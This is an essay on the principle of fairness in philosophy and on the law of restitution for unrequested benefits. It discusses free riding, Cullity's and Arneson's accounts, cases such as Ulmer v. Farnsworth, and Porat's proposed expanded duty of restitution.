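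In *The Principle of Fairness and Natural Duties*, Finley (2021) concludes that the dispute is about what makes a benefit worth its burdens, not about whether duties of fairness must be voluntary. He discusses an example from Simmons (2001). The wells in a village are running dry, and Will is about to dig a deeper one for his family when his neighbours cut a channel from the river through the only place he could have dug. Simmons thinks Will owes them nothing unless he prefers their scheme to supplying himself or doing without. Finley counts the loss of the well as a burden on Will, which may reduce what he owes without always cancelling it. Finley's view seems right if the channel is nearly as good as the well would have been, though Will can still complain that his neighbours left him no choice.

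### Not knowing and not asking

Suppose a newcomer to the village with the bandits has never heard of the sentries and thinks the valley is naturally peaceful. On Simmons's account, he has not accepted the sentries' protection and doesn't owe them a turn on watch. Once somebody explains the scheme to him, he may start to owe turns if he thinks the protection is worth a night on the hillside, but he still owes nothing for the months when he didn't know about it.

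This seems to give people a reason not to find out. Song imagines a woman who suspects that neighbourhood patrols have reduced crime but avoids reading the notices on her door for fear of learning that she ought to join. Following Simmons's own later writing, Song says that her culpable ignorance doesn't release her from the duty. He compares her to a man who flings a door open and hits someone on the other side. Not knowing anyone was there doesn't excuse the man if he should have been more careful.

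The comparison is imperfect. The person behind the door already had a right not to be hit, so ignorance matters only as an excuse. But on Simmons's account, the woman's duty to join the patrols depends partly on her knowing about them, so until she knows, she has no duty to be excused from. A better argument is that she already knows enough. She wants the safer streets, suspects that her neighbours are providing them, and avoids the notices for that reason.

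This answer doesn't cover a man who has simply never wondered why the burglaries stopped. If he owes a turn because he ought to have asked, his duty is based on what he should have known rather than on what he accepted. That is closer to the objective standard of the philosopher Gregory Kavka, who suggested that participants owe their share if the benefits to them really exceed the burdens, whether or not they agree or know where the benefits come from.

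Irrational beliefs raise the same problem, and Song has changed his answer to it. Arneson gives the example of a racist who rejects a scheme because it gives black and white people the same ratio of benefits to costs. In 2012 Song argued that such a person has no duty of fairness, just as someone who turns down a contract for a terrible reason is not a party to it. In 2023 he allowed that the racist might have the duty if the racist is to blame for his beliefs. The first answer fits better with a theory based on voluntary choice, though it lets people escape a duty through bigotry. In *Fairness, self-deception and political obligation*, Renzo (2013) raises a similar objection about people who want a benefit for free and so persuade themselves that they don't need it.

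Simmons wrote in 2001 that those who produce public goods are responsible for telling people what they expect in return. That seems sensible. A resident needn't investigate the origin of every convenience he enjoys, as long as he doesn't ignore a notice on his door. Finley agrees that the producers should explain themselves, but he thinks a person who has never heard of a scheme can already owe it a share, although others may almost never force him to pay until they have made an honest effort to inform him. Debt collectors who turned up without explanation would terrorise him. His view explains much of the feeling that it is wrong to bill people who don't know about a scheme, without supposing that they owe nothing.

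Finley allows rare exceptions. In one example, an elderly man finds a chair beside some rubbish bins, reasonably assumes that its owner has thrown it out, and breaks it up for a sculpture. In fact, the wind had blown it there from beside a removal van. The man then has a stroke and can no longer understand language. Finley thinks the owner may take compensation from him, even though nobody can explain to him why, if the chair was a valuable antique that she needed to sell to buy medicine for her dying child and taking compensation wouldn't distress him much.

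### Wrong but blameless

Arneson argues that requiring knowledge confuses wrongness with culpability. If a man takes someone's car without permission and treats it as his own, he acts wrongly whatever his motives. Whether he deserves blame depends partly on what he knew or should have known. In the same way, Arneson thinks, a person who enjoys a public good without paying his fair share may be acting wrongly even if he doesn't know the facts and can't be blamed. The newcomer to the valley would then have been failing in a duty all along.

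Some philosophers object that a person can't take advantage of others unless he takes something. Arneson replies with the example of a bystander at a robbery who has money fly into his lap. The bystander didn't seek the money, but he does wrong if he keeps it. Arneson says that failing to pay for a public good can be "passive exploitation" of the same kind.

Simmons can accept the distinction between wrongness and culpability and still require knowledge, because some wrongs consist partly in a state of mind. Lying requires believing that what you say is false, so a person who sincerely says something false hasn't lied, even blamelessly. Free riding may also require a certain state of mind, if it means taking advantage of people. The car and the money also differ from the sentries' protection because they already belong to somebody. The owner's right explains why it is wrong to keep them,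 whatever the person holding them believes, and the same is true of the antique chair. The sentries don't own the newcomer's safety, and whether they have any claim on him is the point in dispute.

Arneson also argues that it is inappropriate to require free and voluntary acceptance, or even willing and knowing acceptance, when nobody can choose whether to receive the good. This objection is harder to answer. Two farmers may be equally safe behind the same sentries, yet on Simmons's account one owes a night's watch and the other doesn't, only because the second has never thought about it. That makes sense if free riding is wrong because of the free rider's attitude to the people he relies on. But if it is wrong because he leaves them to do his share of the work, both farmers do the same wrong when they don't keep watch.

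### The man who opens his window

Simmons classes the broadcasts in Nozick's example as an open benefit, because a resident could avoid them only by staying indoors with the windows closed. He calls the man who declines to take his turn an innocent bystander. That description fits someone who hears the broadcasts as he walks down the street or opens his window for some air, but Nozick's man sometimes opens his window to listen. He tries to get the benefit and succeeds, which is the first of the two ways to accept one, and he knows from the list that his neighbours provide it. In this respect he is more like Jones at the well.

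He could protest that he would rather have no broadcasts than give up a day, so he hasn't taken them willingly. But someone can accept a benefit either by trying to get it and succeeding or by taking it willingly and knowingly, and only the second requires thinking the benefit worth its price. Song considers the first way superfluous, because anyone who tries to get a benefit must be taking it willingly and knowingly. Yet by his later definition, a willing recipient must want the good at the price of taking part, and this man doesn't. If that excused him, it would also excuse Jones, provided that Jones thought the water worth carrying home but not worth his share of the digging. Simmons imagines a defender of fair play telling such people that if they weren't prepared to do their part, they shouldn't have taken any benefits. The reply is reasonable here, because leaving a window closed is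 no great hardship when the only reason to open it is to listen.

The man therefore seems to owe something for the programmes he opened his window to hear, but not for those he couldn't help overhearing. If shares are proportional, he might owe only an hour of broadcasting. If he thinks even that is too much, he can stop opening his window to listen and owe nothing for later broadcasts.

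## The view that fairness can require payment without acceptance

Cullity and Arneson, unlike Simmons, think that people can owe a share of the cost of goods they have not accepted. The argument starts with someone who does accept a benefit. A man sneaks into a half-empty private theatre without paying. He takes nobody's seat and blocks nobody's view. Most people think he has done wrong, but it is hard to say why when nobody is worse off.

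Not contributing may leave somebody worse off. Arneson points out that when some beneficiaries don't contribute their share, the others have to contribute more. That is true in a valley where twenty farmers share the watch and five miss their turns, but a theatre won't raise its prices because one person sneaks in. That person might still add to the risk of harm, since the average burden on those who pay grows with the number who don't. Cullity replies that one person in a large group adds very little to this risk, and that most innocent actions carry some small risk of harming somebody.

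Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, argues that the sneak is unfair because of the way he favours himself, like someone who rides without paying on a train where passengers are trusted to pay. There is a play to see only because other people who want to see it accept that they must pay. The sneak relies on them to accept this but doesn't accept it himself, so he claims a privilege that he relies on them not to claim. If this is right, then welfarism, the view that only effects on people's welfare make actions right or wrong, seems to be false.

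Relying on others not to do what you do isn't always unfair. A woman who shops at seven in the morning because the shop is empty would lose that advantage if everyone came at seven. But the people who shop later aren't giving anything up to keep the shop empty for her, whereas the sneak relies on people who are paying for what he enjoys. This account of his unfairness doesn't depend on his having sought the benefit, so Cullity thinks it also applies to some people who had a benefit forced on them.

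### Elves and fishermen

Anyone who extends the principle this far must explain why Nozick's man need not pay for the book. In Cullity's version, a man leaves his shoes outside his house overnight, and elves repair them and send him a bill. The price is fair and the repair is worth that much to him, but he does nothing unfair if he refuses to pay. Cullity contrasts him with the fisherman who keeps polluting the lake after the others have agreed to stop. Their restraint makes the fish healthier but not more numerous, so nobody can say that the fisherman accepts the benefit by keeping a bigger catch.

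To separate the two demands, Cullity asks what would happen if people treated all similar demands as binding. If the man had to pay the elves, then in fairness everyone would have to pay for every unrequested benefit that was worth its price. Commerce would become so inefficient that people would be much poorer than if they had to pay only for what they had agreed to buy. But the fishermen ask each person for a fair sacrifice to save everyone's livelihood, and treating such demands as binding wouldn't leave practically everyone worse off. This test resembles the familiar question "What if everyone did that?", but applies to the demand instead of the refusal. In *What If Everyone Did That?*, Salomon (2025) thinks that the question is a suitable objection to free riding, but that moral theorists were wrong to generalise from it.

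Cullity's full principle has three conditions. A person who receives benefits from a scheme acts unfairly if she doesn't do what it requires of her in return, provided that:

- the scheme leaves her better off even after she has done her part;
- treating all comparable demands as binding would not make practically everyone worse off;
- her refusal is not a legitimate moral protest against the scheme.

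The last condition depends on what she is doing as well as on what is wrong with the scheme. An extortion racket is wrong, but that doesn't excuse a gangster who leaves the work to his associates out of laziness.

The first condition depends on which benefits and costs count. Suppose a town starts keeping its pavements immaculate and charges everyone a reasonable price. A poor resident who was happy with tolerable pavements would be better off with neither the cleaning nor the bill, so he isn't favouring himself by refusing to pay. If the fisherman finds treasure in the belly of one of the healthier fish, the treasure doesn't count as a benefit of the scheme, because the others weren't making sacrifices to produce it. But if cleaning the lake makes the water unsafe for his family to drink, that counts as a cost, because the others would have to justify it or compensate him.

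Cullity also leaves out benefits that depend on other people breaking the rules. Suppose the fish need moderate amounts of a substance that the scheme bans altogether. They recover only because some fishermen keep using it, so the fisherman can say he benefits more from those who ignore the ban than from those who obey it.

In *Public Goods and Fairness* (2008), Cullity tries to explain more deeply why free riding is unfair. He treats fairness as a kind of impartiality and thinks the duty to contribute depends on whether the group ought to be producing the good in the way it does. The shares don't have to be perfectly fair, though very unfair ones might mean that the group ought to run the scheme differently. If the group shouldn't have produced the good at all, a person who had no choice about receiving it can refuse to pay without being unfair. But Cullity also concludes that it can be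 wrong to be unwilling to pay for a public good one never receives.

On this later view, receiving a good is neither necessary nor sufficient for the duty to pay. The duty looks more like a share of a job that the group ought to do than a debt for a benefit. Newey (2015) complains that Cullity's idea of fairness as "appropriate impartiality" is very vague, which matters because people tend to judge vague questions in their own favour.

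### The tiger fence

Suppose tigers are threatening a village, and someone proposes that everyone help collect wood for a fence. One villager refuses. Once the fence is up he can't avoid being safer, just as Nozick's man couldn't avoid hearing the broadcasts when he went out. But Cullity points out several differences. The fence is clearly worth more to each villager than the work, everyone's share is fair, and the builders can't protect anyone without protecting everyone, which Arneson makes a condition of the duty. The builders also can't let people choose whether to be protected, whereas the man with the books could have asked people whether they wanted them.

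Defenders of the principle think these differences matter because they affect what people could reasonably demand of one another. If the villagers met to agree in good faith on principles to live by, and nobody could claim special privileges, it would be unreasonable for one of them to propose doing without a fence when the danger is great and the work is light. It would also be unreasonable for him to propose that the others build it while he stays at home, because they could give any reason he gave for exempting himself. The reasonable proposal is that everyone helps. If the villagers discussed unsolicited books instead, any of them could reasonably insist that nobody should have to pay for a book without agreeing to buy it, since people who wanted books could still get them.

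This argument is strongest when a good is important and each person's share of the cost is small, and Klosko requires that the good be one people need for an acceptable life. Taylor thinks the principle can also cover parks, museums and other goods that justice doesn't require, as long as people pay in proportion to what they gain. He argues that when costs are shared fairly in this way, people can owe payment for a good they neither accepted nor need. But charging in proportion to benefit doesn't resolve the complaint that people have to pay without having been asked.

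### Shared preferences

Trifan (2020), in *What makes free riding wrongful?*, explains why free riding is wrong by appealing to what the people in a scheme actually want. As Brown (2023) presents this view, a person who doesn't contribute fails to be impartial if he and the others all prefer to receive the good without contributing to it. For example, every villager would like the fence to go up while he stays at home. The villager who does stay at home acts on a wish that the others share but have set aside.

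This account can explain, without considering the effects on commerce, why the man need not pay the elves. They don't share his wish for free shoe repairs, because they want his money. The account also fits Song's vegetarian, who doesn't want the filtered water even for free and so lacks the preference that the other villagers have set aside.

Brown objects that the account doesn't fit widespread beliefs about fairness, and it's easy to think of a case where it doesn't. Suppose the sentries in the valley are proud of their work and would be sorry to give it up. They have no wish to be safe without contributing, so the farmer who stays in bed isn't indulging a wish they share. But it would be odd if their public spirit made his refusal fair.

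Brown argues instead that unfairness arises when people are willing to let others work for their good but unwilling to return the favour. Miguel, a runner, jogs at night in a park that thousands of volunteers keep safe, and he never takes a turn on patrol. On this account, it doesn't matter whether the volunteers would rather be at home. But Brown also thinks Miguel's case is more like Neda's than most philosophers allow. Neda wakes to find that elves have cleared the snow from her drive and billed her for it. Brown's view also requires revising familiar claims about duties to vote and pay taxes.

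*Kantian Free Riding* offers a third explanation, that free riders refuse to do their part regardless of what other people prefer. The farmer stays in bed without caring whether the sentries would like to do the same. The early shopper differs from a free rider because she might gladly come at another time if her neighbours also wanted the shop to themselves. The explanation also solves the problem of the proud sentries, but it works less well for a farmer who would get up if he knew how tired the sentries were but has never asked them.

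### Taking and merely benefiting

The political philosopher David Estlund, whom Arneson quotes, doubts that people who merely benefit from others' work are free riding. He suggests that a person must take *something* to take advantage of others, and it is hard to show that most citizens take what the state provides. Arneson answers with his idea of passive exploitation, but his example involves stolen money, which belongs to someone else.

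In *Fair Play Externalism and the Obligation to Relinquish*, Frigault (2024) discusses a case with no surviving owner. A courier leaves a parcel at the wrong door, and the woman it was meant for dies without heirs before anyone notices the mistake. Frigault thinks the man who received it arguably still has a flawed claim to the contents, but admits that intuitions may vary. Even this parcel once belonged to somebody, which is not true of the villagers' safety.

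Cullity has a better reply to Estlund. He asks what taking a benefit adds to the wrong. A fare dodger intends to get the benefit of the bus, but so do the passengers who pay, so this intention isn't what makes him unfair. He can also be unfair without having planned a free ride. If he boards expecting to pay a conductor, finds that there isn't one, and decides to keep his money, he is as unfair as a passenger who planned it. All fare dodgers share the intention not to pay for something that exists only because others are willing to pay for it, and the fisherman has this intention too.

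The fisherman might object that he would prefer that nobody contributed, so he isn't claiming a privilege just for himself. Cullity thinks this preference is irrational, since the scheme is saving the fisherman's livelihood. A fare dodger might just as irrationally prefer a town where nobody paid and there were no buses, and that wouldn't excuse him.

As Cullity recognises, this argument doesn't prove that taking is irrelevant, because something that doesn't make an action unfair by itself might do so in combination with other things. But someone who thinks taking matters still has to explain why. Song's point about intentionally making an exception of oneself is about wanting a good rather than taking it, since the fisherman can want clean water without taking any. Cullity's free rider realises, or ought to realise, that the good is worth paying for, while Song's must actually want it at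 that price. They can therefore agree about a fisherman who wants clean water and pretends not to, but are likely to disagree about one who sincerely, but foolishly, doesn't care what happens to the fish.

Frigault greatly extends the idea that people can free ride without taking a benefit. He describes an experiment on buses in Queensland, Australia, in which volunteers with empty fare cards asked drivers to let them ride anyway. Over more than 1,500 attempts, drivers let white volunteers ride 72% of the time and black volunteers 36% of the time. Frigault argues that those who gain from such patterns can be free riders whatever they want or believe, and that they ought to give up some of their gains for redistribution. This goes well beyond the tiger fence case, because black passengers did no work to produce the advantage that white passengers enjoy, so whatever white passengers owe them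 isn't a share of the burden of producing it.

### From unfairness to force

Cullity's 1995 principle gives the other fishermen no right to payment, and he argues that they may not collect it by force. If they could enforce their own complaint, in fairness everyone else could enforce theirs, and practically everyone is better off leaving enforcement to the police. Fishermen who enforced their complaint themselves would be claiming a privilege while relying on others to give it up, which is what they accuse the fisherman who hasn't paid of doing.

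Cullity allows force when it is part of the scheme, as when a state backs its taxes with penalties. If the scheme meets his three conditions with the penalties included, the authorities may fairly use the penalties. The defenders' argument about reasonable deliberation also suggests that people may be justified in adopting a scheme with penalties if the good is important enough and they can't reasonably expect to get it otherwise. By 2008, Cullity had concluded that forcing people to contribute to public goods can be right, and that a community often doesn't have to try voluntary methods first. His argument covers only democratic societies, though he leaves open that someone could defend taxation elsewhere on other grounds.

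Wellman objects that it is paternalistic to force people to pay on the grounds that they benefit. Arneson replies that a paternalist restricts a person's liberty for that person's own good, whereas the purpose here is to protect those who do their share from those who don't. On this view, forcing the fisherman to pay can be justified even if he is right that free riding is in his interest.

This answers the charge of paternalism, but not the complaint of a hermit who lives at the edge of the village and would rather face the tigers than have anything to do with his neighbours. The villagers can tell him that their terms are reasonable for people who live together, but he has never wanted to live with them. Cullity reports that critics think it begs the question to use a group's own terms to justify compelling an outsider to join. A state also takes away some of people's independence, so it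 is harder to show that everyone gains from a state than that everyone gains from a fence. Cullity doubts that anyone could show that everyone gains from a state without first explaining how much autonomy is worth. Arneson suspects that he and his critics fundamentally disagree about whether people may be forced to pay for goods they had no choice about receiving.

### Someone who works alone

Simmons also holds that the duty arises only within a genuine cooperative practice, and that whether one exists depends on the motives of those who provide the benefits. He doubts that citizens of large modern states have the right motives. Arneson agrees that there is no duty unless people intend to cooperate and share the burdens fairly, but he thinks most taxpayers do intend this. For those who have never thought about it, he suggests that a latent intention may be enough, meaning one they would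 form if somebody explained what they were doing.

A scheme matters partly because it has rules. Tosi (2018), in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, compares these rules to the terms of a contract, because they settle what a beneficiary owes. On his view, playing fair means treating oneself as subject to the same rules as the others. He agrees with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin that a man who stops to enjoy a street musician and then walks on without paying may be selfish but breaks no obligation. People constantly benefit from positive externalities, and Tosi thinks it would be absurd if they had to pay for them all.

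Tosi also discusses Daniel McDermott, who denies that it matters morally whether a benefit comes from a scheme or from an individual. McDermott seems right that the number of producers doesn't matter. But unlike the musician's listener, a farmer who stays in bed exempts himself from a rule, one that the sentries are keeping.

Under Arneson's version of the principle, the woman who dug the drain alone has no claim on her neighbour. He adds that if people could have negotiated but chose not to, the benefit they provide is a gift.

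Cullity's version is less simple, because he doesn't require cooperation. He defines a "scheme" as any actual or potential practice that confers benefits by making requirements of the beneficiaries. In one of his examples, a man moves to an area where leaving shoes outside counts as asking someone to mend them, but he doesn't know this. Cullity thinks the man ought to pay even if each repairer works alone and for profit, because the convention is fair and lets people choose whether to have their shoes mended. Similarly, if landowners in the farmer's district had always shared the cost of drains with the neighbours who gained from them, her neighbour might well owe her his £150.

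Without such a custom, the farmer's bill would be much like the elves'. Her neighbour's dry field also resembles the treasure in the fish, since she wasn't paying to produce it. Cullity leaves the treasure out because the fisherman doesn't depend on the others' willingness to pay *for treasure*. The neighbour likewise doesn't depend on the farmer's willingness to pay for drying his field. This holds even though the treasure was a fluke and anyone could have foreseen the dry field.

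The farmer's self-interest alone doesn't defeat her claim to payment, because the fishermen have a claim even though they clean up the lake to save their own livelihoods. But each fisherman takes on a burden he could have left to the others, and the scheme works only because enough of them do their share. The farmer would have dug the same drain if the next field had been empty, so the principle doesn't require her neighbour to pay for a benefit that was only a by-product of her own project.

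A lone producer has a better case if the work makes sense only because it benefits other people too. Suppose the drain had cost £1,700, which is £200 more than it is worth to the farmer but less than it is worth to her and her neighbour together. If she digs it without consulting him and then asks him for £200 to cover her loss, she is still in the elves' position, because a single conversation would have got his agreement. But suppose the drain dries three hundred small plots as well as her own field, and she can't negotiate with all the owners. Arneson holds that anyone may start a scheme without special permission. If she publishes fair terms and most of the owners begin to pay, the rest owe their shares too, both to her and to the owners who have paid.

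If nobody else pays, Arneson's principle gives her no claim, because there is no cooperative scheme for the owners to exploit. Brown's reciprocity account is more favourable to her, because the owners are happy to let her work for their benefit and give nothing in return. Even this account probably would not help the farmer who dug the original drain, because she was working only for herself.

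## The law of restitution: when a recipient must pay for an unrequested benefit

If the farmer sued her neighbour for £150, she would almost certainly lose. Under the common law, which English judges developed and most American states inherited, someone who provides a benefit that nobody asked for usually can't charge for it. *In Defence of Quasi-Contract* (Priel, 2011) gives the example of a painter who paints a homeowner's house while she is away, wrongly thinking she ordered the work. She doesn't have to pay him, even if she likes the house better, its market value has risen, and she had meant to have it painted exactly that way.

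If a courier mistakenly leaves someone a parcel meant for another person, she must give it back. Priel explains that returning a parcel puts her where she was before, but she can't return a coat of paint. She can only hand over money, and a court that made her do so would in effect be forcing a contract on her. The legal scholar Jack Beatson argued that the paint hasn't enriched her at all. Priel disagrees, because almost any service is worth something to the recipient, and both sides could bring evidence about how much.

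He puts more weight on choice. If painters could do the work first and charge for it later, they would have less need to find willing customers. People are also usually the best judges of what will improve their own lives, and many would mind losing the choice even if the painter had chosen well. Performing an unrequested service also usually requires interfering with another person's body or property. Priel notes that this last objection doesn't apply to people who create spillovers while pursuing their own interests, and the farmer never entered her neighbour's field. But the neighbour can't return the benefit of a drier field, and the farmer could easily have asked him first.

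### Hume's repairs

The philosopher Michael Sandel tells how David Hume once had to argue about an unrequested benefit in court. Hume let his house in Edinburgh to James Boswell, who sublet it. The subtenant decided that the house needed repairs and hired a contractor, who sent the bill to Hume. Hume refused to pay for work he hadn't ordered, arguing that if he had to, tradesmen could go about Edinburgh making whatever repairs they saw fit and billing the owners. The court ordered him to pay. Butt's *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'* takes its title from Hume's description of the idea that an owner must pay for such work.

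Hume's objection is a good one against a rule that lets any tradesman repair any house and bill the owner. But the subtenant had hired this contractor, who maintained that the work was necessary. If he was right, Hume would probably have had to pay for it eventually. Still, the subtenant was the contractor's customer, and it isn't obvious why the contractor shouldn't have billed the subtenant instead.

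### When courts make recipients pay

Porat (2009), in *Private Production of Public Goods*, sorts the American exceptions to the rule into five groups. The best known is rescue. In *Cotnam v. Wisdom*, decided in Arkansas in 1907, a doctor operated on a man left unconscious by a street accident, and the court held that the doctor could collect a fee. The patient died without waking up, so the fee did not depend on the operation's success.

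A rescuer who saves someone's property can also recover a reasonable charge, but one who saves a life can recover only for professional services. The rich man in Sidgwick's example would legally owe nothing to the poor man who pulled him out of the water, though he would owe a doctor who revived him on the bank. The usual explanation is that doctors expect payment for such work and passers-by don't.

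If two people are each liable for the whole of the same debt and one pays it all, he can recover the other's share, even if the other never agreed to the payment. Similarly, when a co-owner stops paying his part of the taxes and mortgage on a property, the other owners may pay it and recover the money from him. Someone whose lawsuit wins money for a whole group, such as an heir whose suit increases the value of an estate, can sometimes make the others share the legal costs, even if they refused to support the case.

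The remaining cases involve mistake. People who pay money by mistake can often get it back. Those who perform a service by mistake have a harder time recovering payment, as the painter did, but they sometimes succeed. In *Challenge Air Transport*, a 1988 Florida case, an airline had carried passengers who held another airline's tickets, because it wrongly believed that the two airlines had a reimbursement agreement. The court held that the first airline could, under certain conditions, recover from the one that had issued the tickets.

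Porat finds three conditions that most of these cases meet: it was impractical to reach an agreement beforehand, the benefactor was pursuing his own interests and benefited the other person only incidentally, and he protected something people already had rather than creating something new. Rescue is a clear exception to the second condition. Self-interest counted against the benefactor in the discussion of gratitude, but here it counts in his favour, because someone who would have incurred the cost for his own sake is unlikely to be providing benefits to strangers just to charge them. The farmer's self-interest is therefore no obstacle to her claim in court. Her difficulty is with the first condition, since she had only one neighbour and could have talked to him beforehand.

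The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, keeps the same starting point. Under its final 2011 text, someone who voluntarily provides a benefit without being asked cannot recover payment for it unless the circumstances justified acting without a contract. A court also may not make an innocent recipient pay for something he should have been free to refuse.

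### Benefits that nobody can deny

It is hard to contradict a recipient who says he never wanted his house painted, but much easier to contradict one who says he never wanted money. The English lawyers Robert Goff and Gareth Jones therefore proposed that people should pay for services that had "incontrovertibly benefited" them. By their 1978 definition, which Davis quotes in *Nozick's Argument for the Legitimacy of the Welfare State*, a person has been incontrovertibly benefited if he has made an immediate financial gain that he can realise, or has been spared an expense that he would otherwise have had to meet. Goff and Jones hoped that English courts would adopt this principle.

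The ticket case fits the proposal well, because the airline that sold the tickets had been paid to carry those passengers and was spared the cost when another airline carried them. Hume's case may fit too, if his house really needed the repairs. But the rise in the painted house's value isn't an immediate gain unless the owner is about to sell. And if she had been about to hire a painter herself, she has saved an expense, so Goff and Jones would apparently make her pay, although she owes nothing under the rule as Priel states it.

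English judges have used the idea of incontrovertible benefit since then, but mainly to decide whether a person has been enriched. A claimant has to prove more than that, as an older Scottish case shows. In *Edinburgh and District Tramways Co Ltd v Courtenay* (1908), an advertising firm rented space on the upper decks of a company's trams and had to supply the boards for its advertisements. The company then built new trams that already had suitable boards, and sued the firm for the cost of fitting them. The firm had plainly saved an expense, but it owed nothing because the company had lost nothing by providing the benefit. Lord Dunedin, one of the judges, compared the company to a man who heats his house and then asks his neighbour, warmed by the fire, to pay for some of the coal.

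In 2017 the UK Supreme Court took a similar view of incidental benefits in an English tax case, *Investment Trust Companies*. So even if the neighbour sold his extra crop for £300 and the drain was clearly the cause, the farmer would still have to show that drying his field caused her a loss, which it didn't.

### The flooded quarry

The decided case closest to the farmer's is *Ulmer v. Farnsworth*, from Maine in 1888. Mary Ulmer and her co-owners pumped water out of their lime quarry. Water from James Farnsworth's nearby quarry drained through a third quarry between them into Ulmer's, which was deeper, so her pump removed his water too. The owners sued Farnsworth for a share of the cost, arguing that the pumping kept his quarry from flooding.

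They had two good arguments. Their lawyer said that when a man silently watches others do valuable work for him, knowing they expect to be paid, a court may treat his silence as agreement. Modern lawyers call this *free acceptance*. Priel repeats a familiar example from the legal scholar Peter Birks, in which a householder sees a window-cleaner start work, hides until the work is done, and then refuses to pay. Birks thought the householder should have to pay, because he could easily have told the man to stop.

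The court held that Farnsworth had no right to interfere with a pump on someone else's land, so he had no duty to announce that he wouldn't pay for it. This seems correct, because silence is evidence of agreement only if speaking would have made a difference. The owners would have kept pumping whatever he said, since their own quarry would otherwise have filled with water. The judges called his benefit "merely incidental" to work that the owners had to do anyway.

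The other argument was about custom. Witnesses testified that quarry owners in the district who benefited from a neighbour's pump paid one cent for every cask of lime burned from the rock they took out. If that was the custom, Farnsworth resembled the man in Cullity's example who leaves his shoes outside in a place where people treat this as a request for repairs. The judges found the evidence weak. The price had varied, the practice was recent enough for some witnesses to remember its beginning, and many of those who paid had made contracts to do so. The judges also held that even a well-proved local custom could only help them interpret an existing contract, and couldn't create a debt for someone who had agreed to nothing.

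Here the court was stricter than Cullity, and perhaps stricter than necessary. If everyone in the district had paid a fixed and reasonable rate for generations, the usual worries about valuing the benefit would have carried little weight. The court could still have objected that Farnsworth had no way to refuse the benefit, unlike the man with the shoes, who could have taken them indoors.

The airline had sold tickets and so owed its passengers a flight, whereas Farnsworth didn't owe anyone a dry quarry. He might have drained it himself or shut it down, and a court that made him pay would have had to guess which he would have done.

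### Porat's proposal

In *The Ubiquity of the Benefit Principle* (1994), the legal scholar Richard Epstein argued that the principle of paying for benefits received appears throughout the law, not just in a few odd exceptions. Porat's list supports him to some extent, since it includes estates, mortgages, emergency surgery and the transport of passengers. But in nearly all these cases the recipient already had a debt, a share in some property or an urgent need. The cases therefore don't show that a gain alone is enough to create a duty to pay, and it wasn't enough in Farnsworth's case.

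Porat would change the law so that recipients more often had to pay for unrequested benefits. In his main example, a landowner is considering a building that would cost, say, £15,000. It would be worth £10,000 to him and another £10,000 to his neighbours together. Everyone would be better off if they shared the cost, but free riding keeps the owner from raising the money, so he doesn't build. Under Porat's *expanded duty of restitution*, he could build first and then collect £7,500 from them, half the cost. The owner would gain £2,500, and so would the neighbours as a group.

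Courts might overvalue the benefit. If the building is worth only £4,000 to the neighbours but a judge thinks it is worth £10,000, the owner can make them pay for a project that costs more than it is worth to everyone combined. So Porat limits each recipient's payment to the lower of the benefit that nobody could reasonably dispute and a share of the reasonable cost. A rise in a home's market price would count as an indisputable benefit, as would a fall in insurance premiums after someone hires guards for the street, but the pleasure of looking at a new park would not. People whose homes had gone up in value could wait to pay until they sold them, so that nobody had to borrow to pay for an improvement they hadn't ordered.

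Porat would apply the duty only where agreement was impractical and neither the market nor the government would supply the benefit. This limit partly answers an objection he takes from Oren Bar-Gill and Lucian Bebchuk. They imagine a market in which sellers can provide goods without asking and then sue for their value. Judges can't tell exactly what the goods are worth, so sellers of poor goods are overpaid and more of them enter the market. Buyers who put a low value on the goods try to avoid the market. Judges then raise their estimates to match the buyers who remain, which drives out still more buyers, and the market may collapse. Porat replies that this is a reason to make sellers ask first when they can, and that his proposal is for cases where they can't.

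Porat also denies that the duty would violate people's autonomy. If someone's insurance premium falls by £100 because a neighbour hires guards, and he has to pay £60 towards them, he still has £40 more than before and has given up nothing he wanted. This argument works well where only money is at stake, and for businesses that care only about profit. It is less convincing for a man who loves his house, never intends to sell it, and now has a debt secured on it because somebody else's building raised its price. Porat suggests that the government could license projects in advance, or that recipients could vote on them, which would make the charge more like a tax. He admits that a vote might bring back the free riding that the duty was meant to prevent, although a secret ballot could help.

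Porat's proposal wouldn't help the farmer, who could have reached an agreement with her one neighbour and would have dug the drain anyway. Porat thinks the duty is less important when a benefit will be produced regardless, and he wouldn't make the neighbours of a profitable shopping mall pay for the convenience. But suppose a drain costs £9,000 and is worth £1,500 to the farmer and £50 to each of three hundred smallholders. If everyone pays in proportion to their gain, each smallholder owes about £27. Unlike Arneson, Porat could let the farmer collect before anyone had paid and without a cooperative scheme.

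She would then have to bring up to three hundred claims for £27 each, against people who know more than she does about how wet their land used to be. Porat accepts that the duty no longer serves its purpose when a benefit is small, uneven and spread over many people. This is a serious limitation, because having more recipients makes it harder both to reach an agreement with them and to collect from them. His examples are accordingly of medium size, with twenty flats that gain from a change in the planning rules and thirty houses that gain from a security patrol.

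### Why harms are different

If the farmer's drain had flooded the next field, her neighbour could probably have made her pay for the damage. Economists find it puzzling that she can't charge him for drying it. Cooter and Porat (2019), in *Torts and Restitution*, argue that the reason for making people bear the harms they cause is also a reason for letting them collect for the benefits they provide, because people will then consider all the effects of their actions. Dari-Mattiacci (2009), in *Negative Liability*, also treats harms and benefits as symmetrical problems, and observes that the law has no general rule that makes people pay for the benefits they receive as wrongdoers pay for the losses they cause.

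Part of the reason the law treats harms and benefits differently is easy to explain. If nobody had to pay for harm, a factory owner could ruin a village for a small profit, whereas an unpaid benefactor would at worst stop providing the benefit. But Porat thinks it is harder to explain why a benefactor can't act first and settle the price afterwards, as drivers can. Drivers don't need permission from every pedestrian they expose to some risk. They may drive first and pay for any injury later, even though pedestrians have a right not to be injured.

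Porat's answer depends on what would happen if people needed consent both to put others at risk and to charge them for benefits. Suppose an activity would put a thousand people at risk, and each of them has a right to forbid it. The person who wants to carry it out needs all thousand to agree, so any one of them can hold out for a large part of the profit. Suppose instead that a project would benefit a thousand people, none of whom has to pay. The organiser may need contributions from only eight or nine hundred of them, or even five hundred, and no one person can stop her. Free riding can still prevent a worthwhile project, but requiring consent from everyone put at risk would end driving and most manufacturing.

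This is a good explanation of why the two rules might have developed differently, although the difference is one of degree. As Porat concedes, if everyone behaved strategically, holding out and free riding would be about equally destructive. He also mentions Dari-Mattiacci's point about enforcement. The threat of having to pay for negligence can make people careful enough that no one has to pay. A reward for useful work has to be paid every time someone does the work, so courts could have far more claims to hear.

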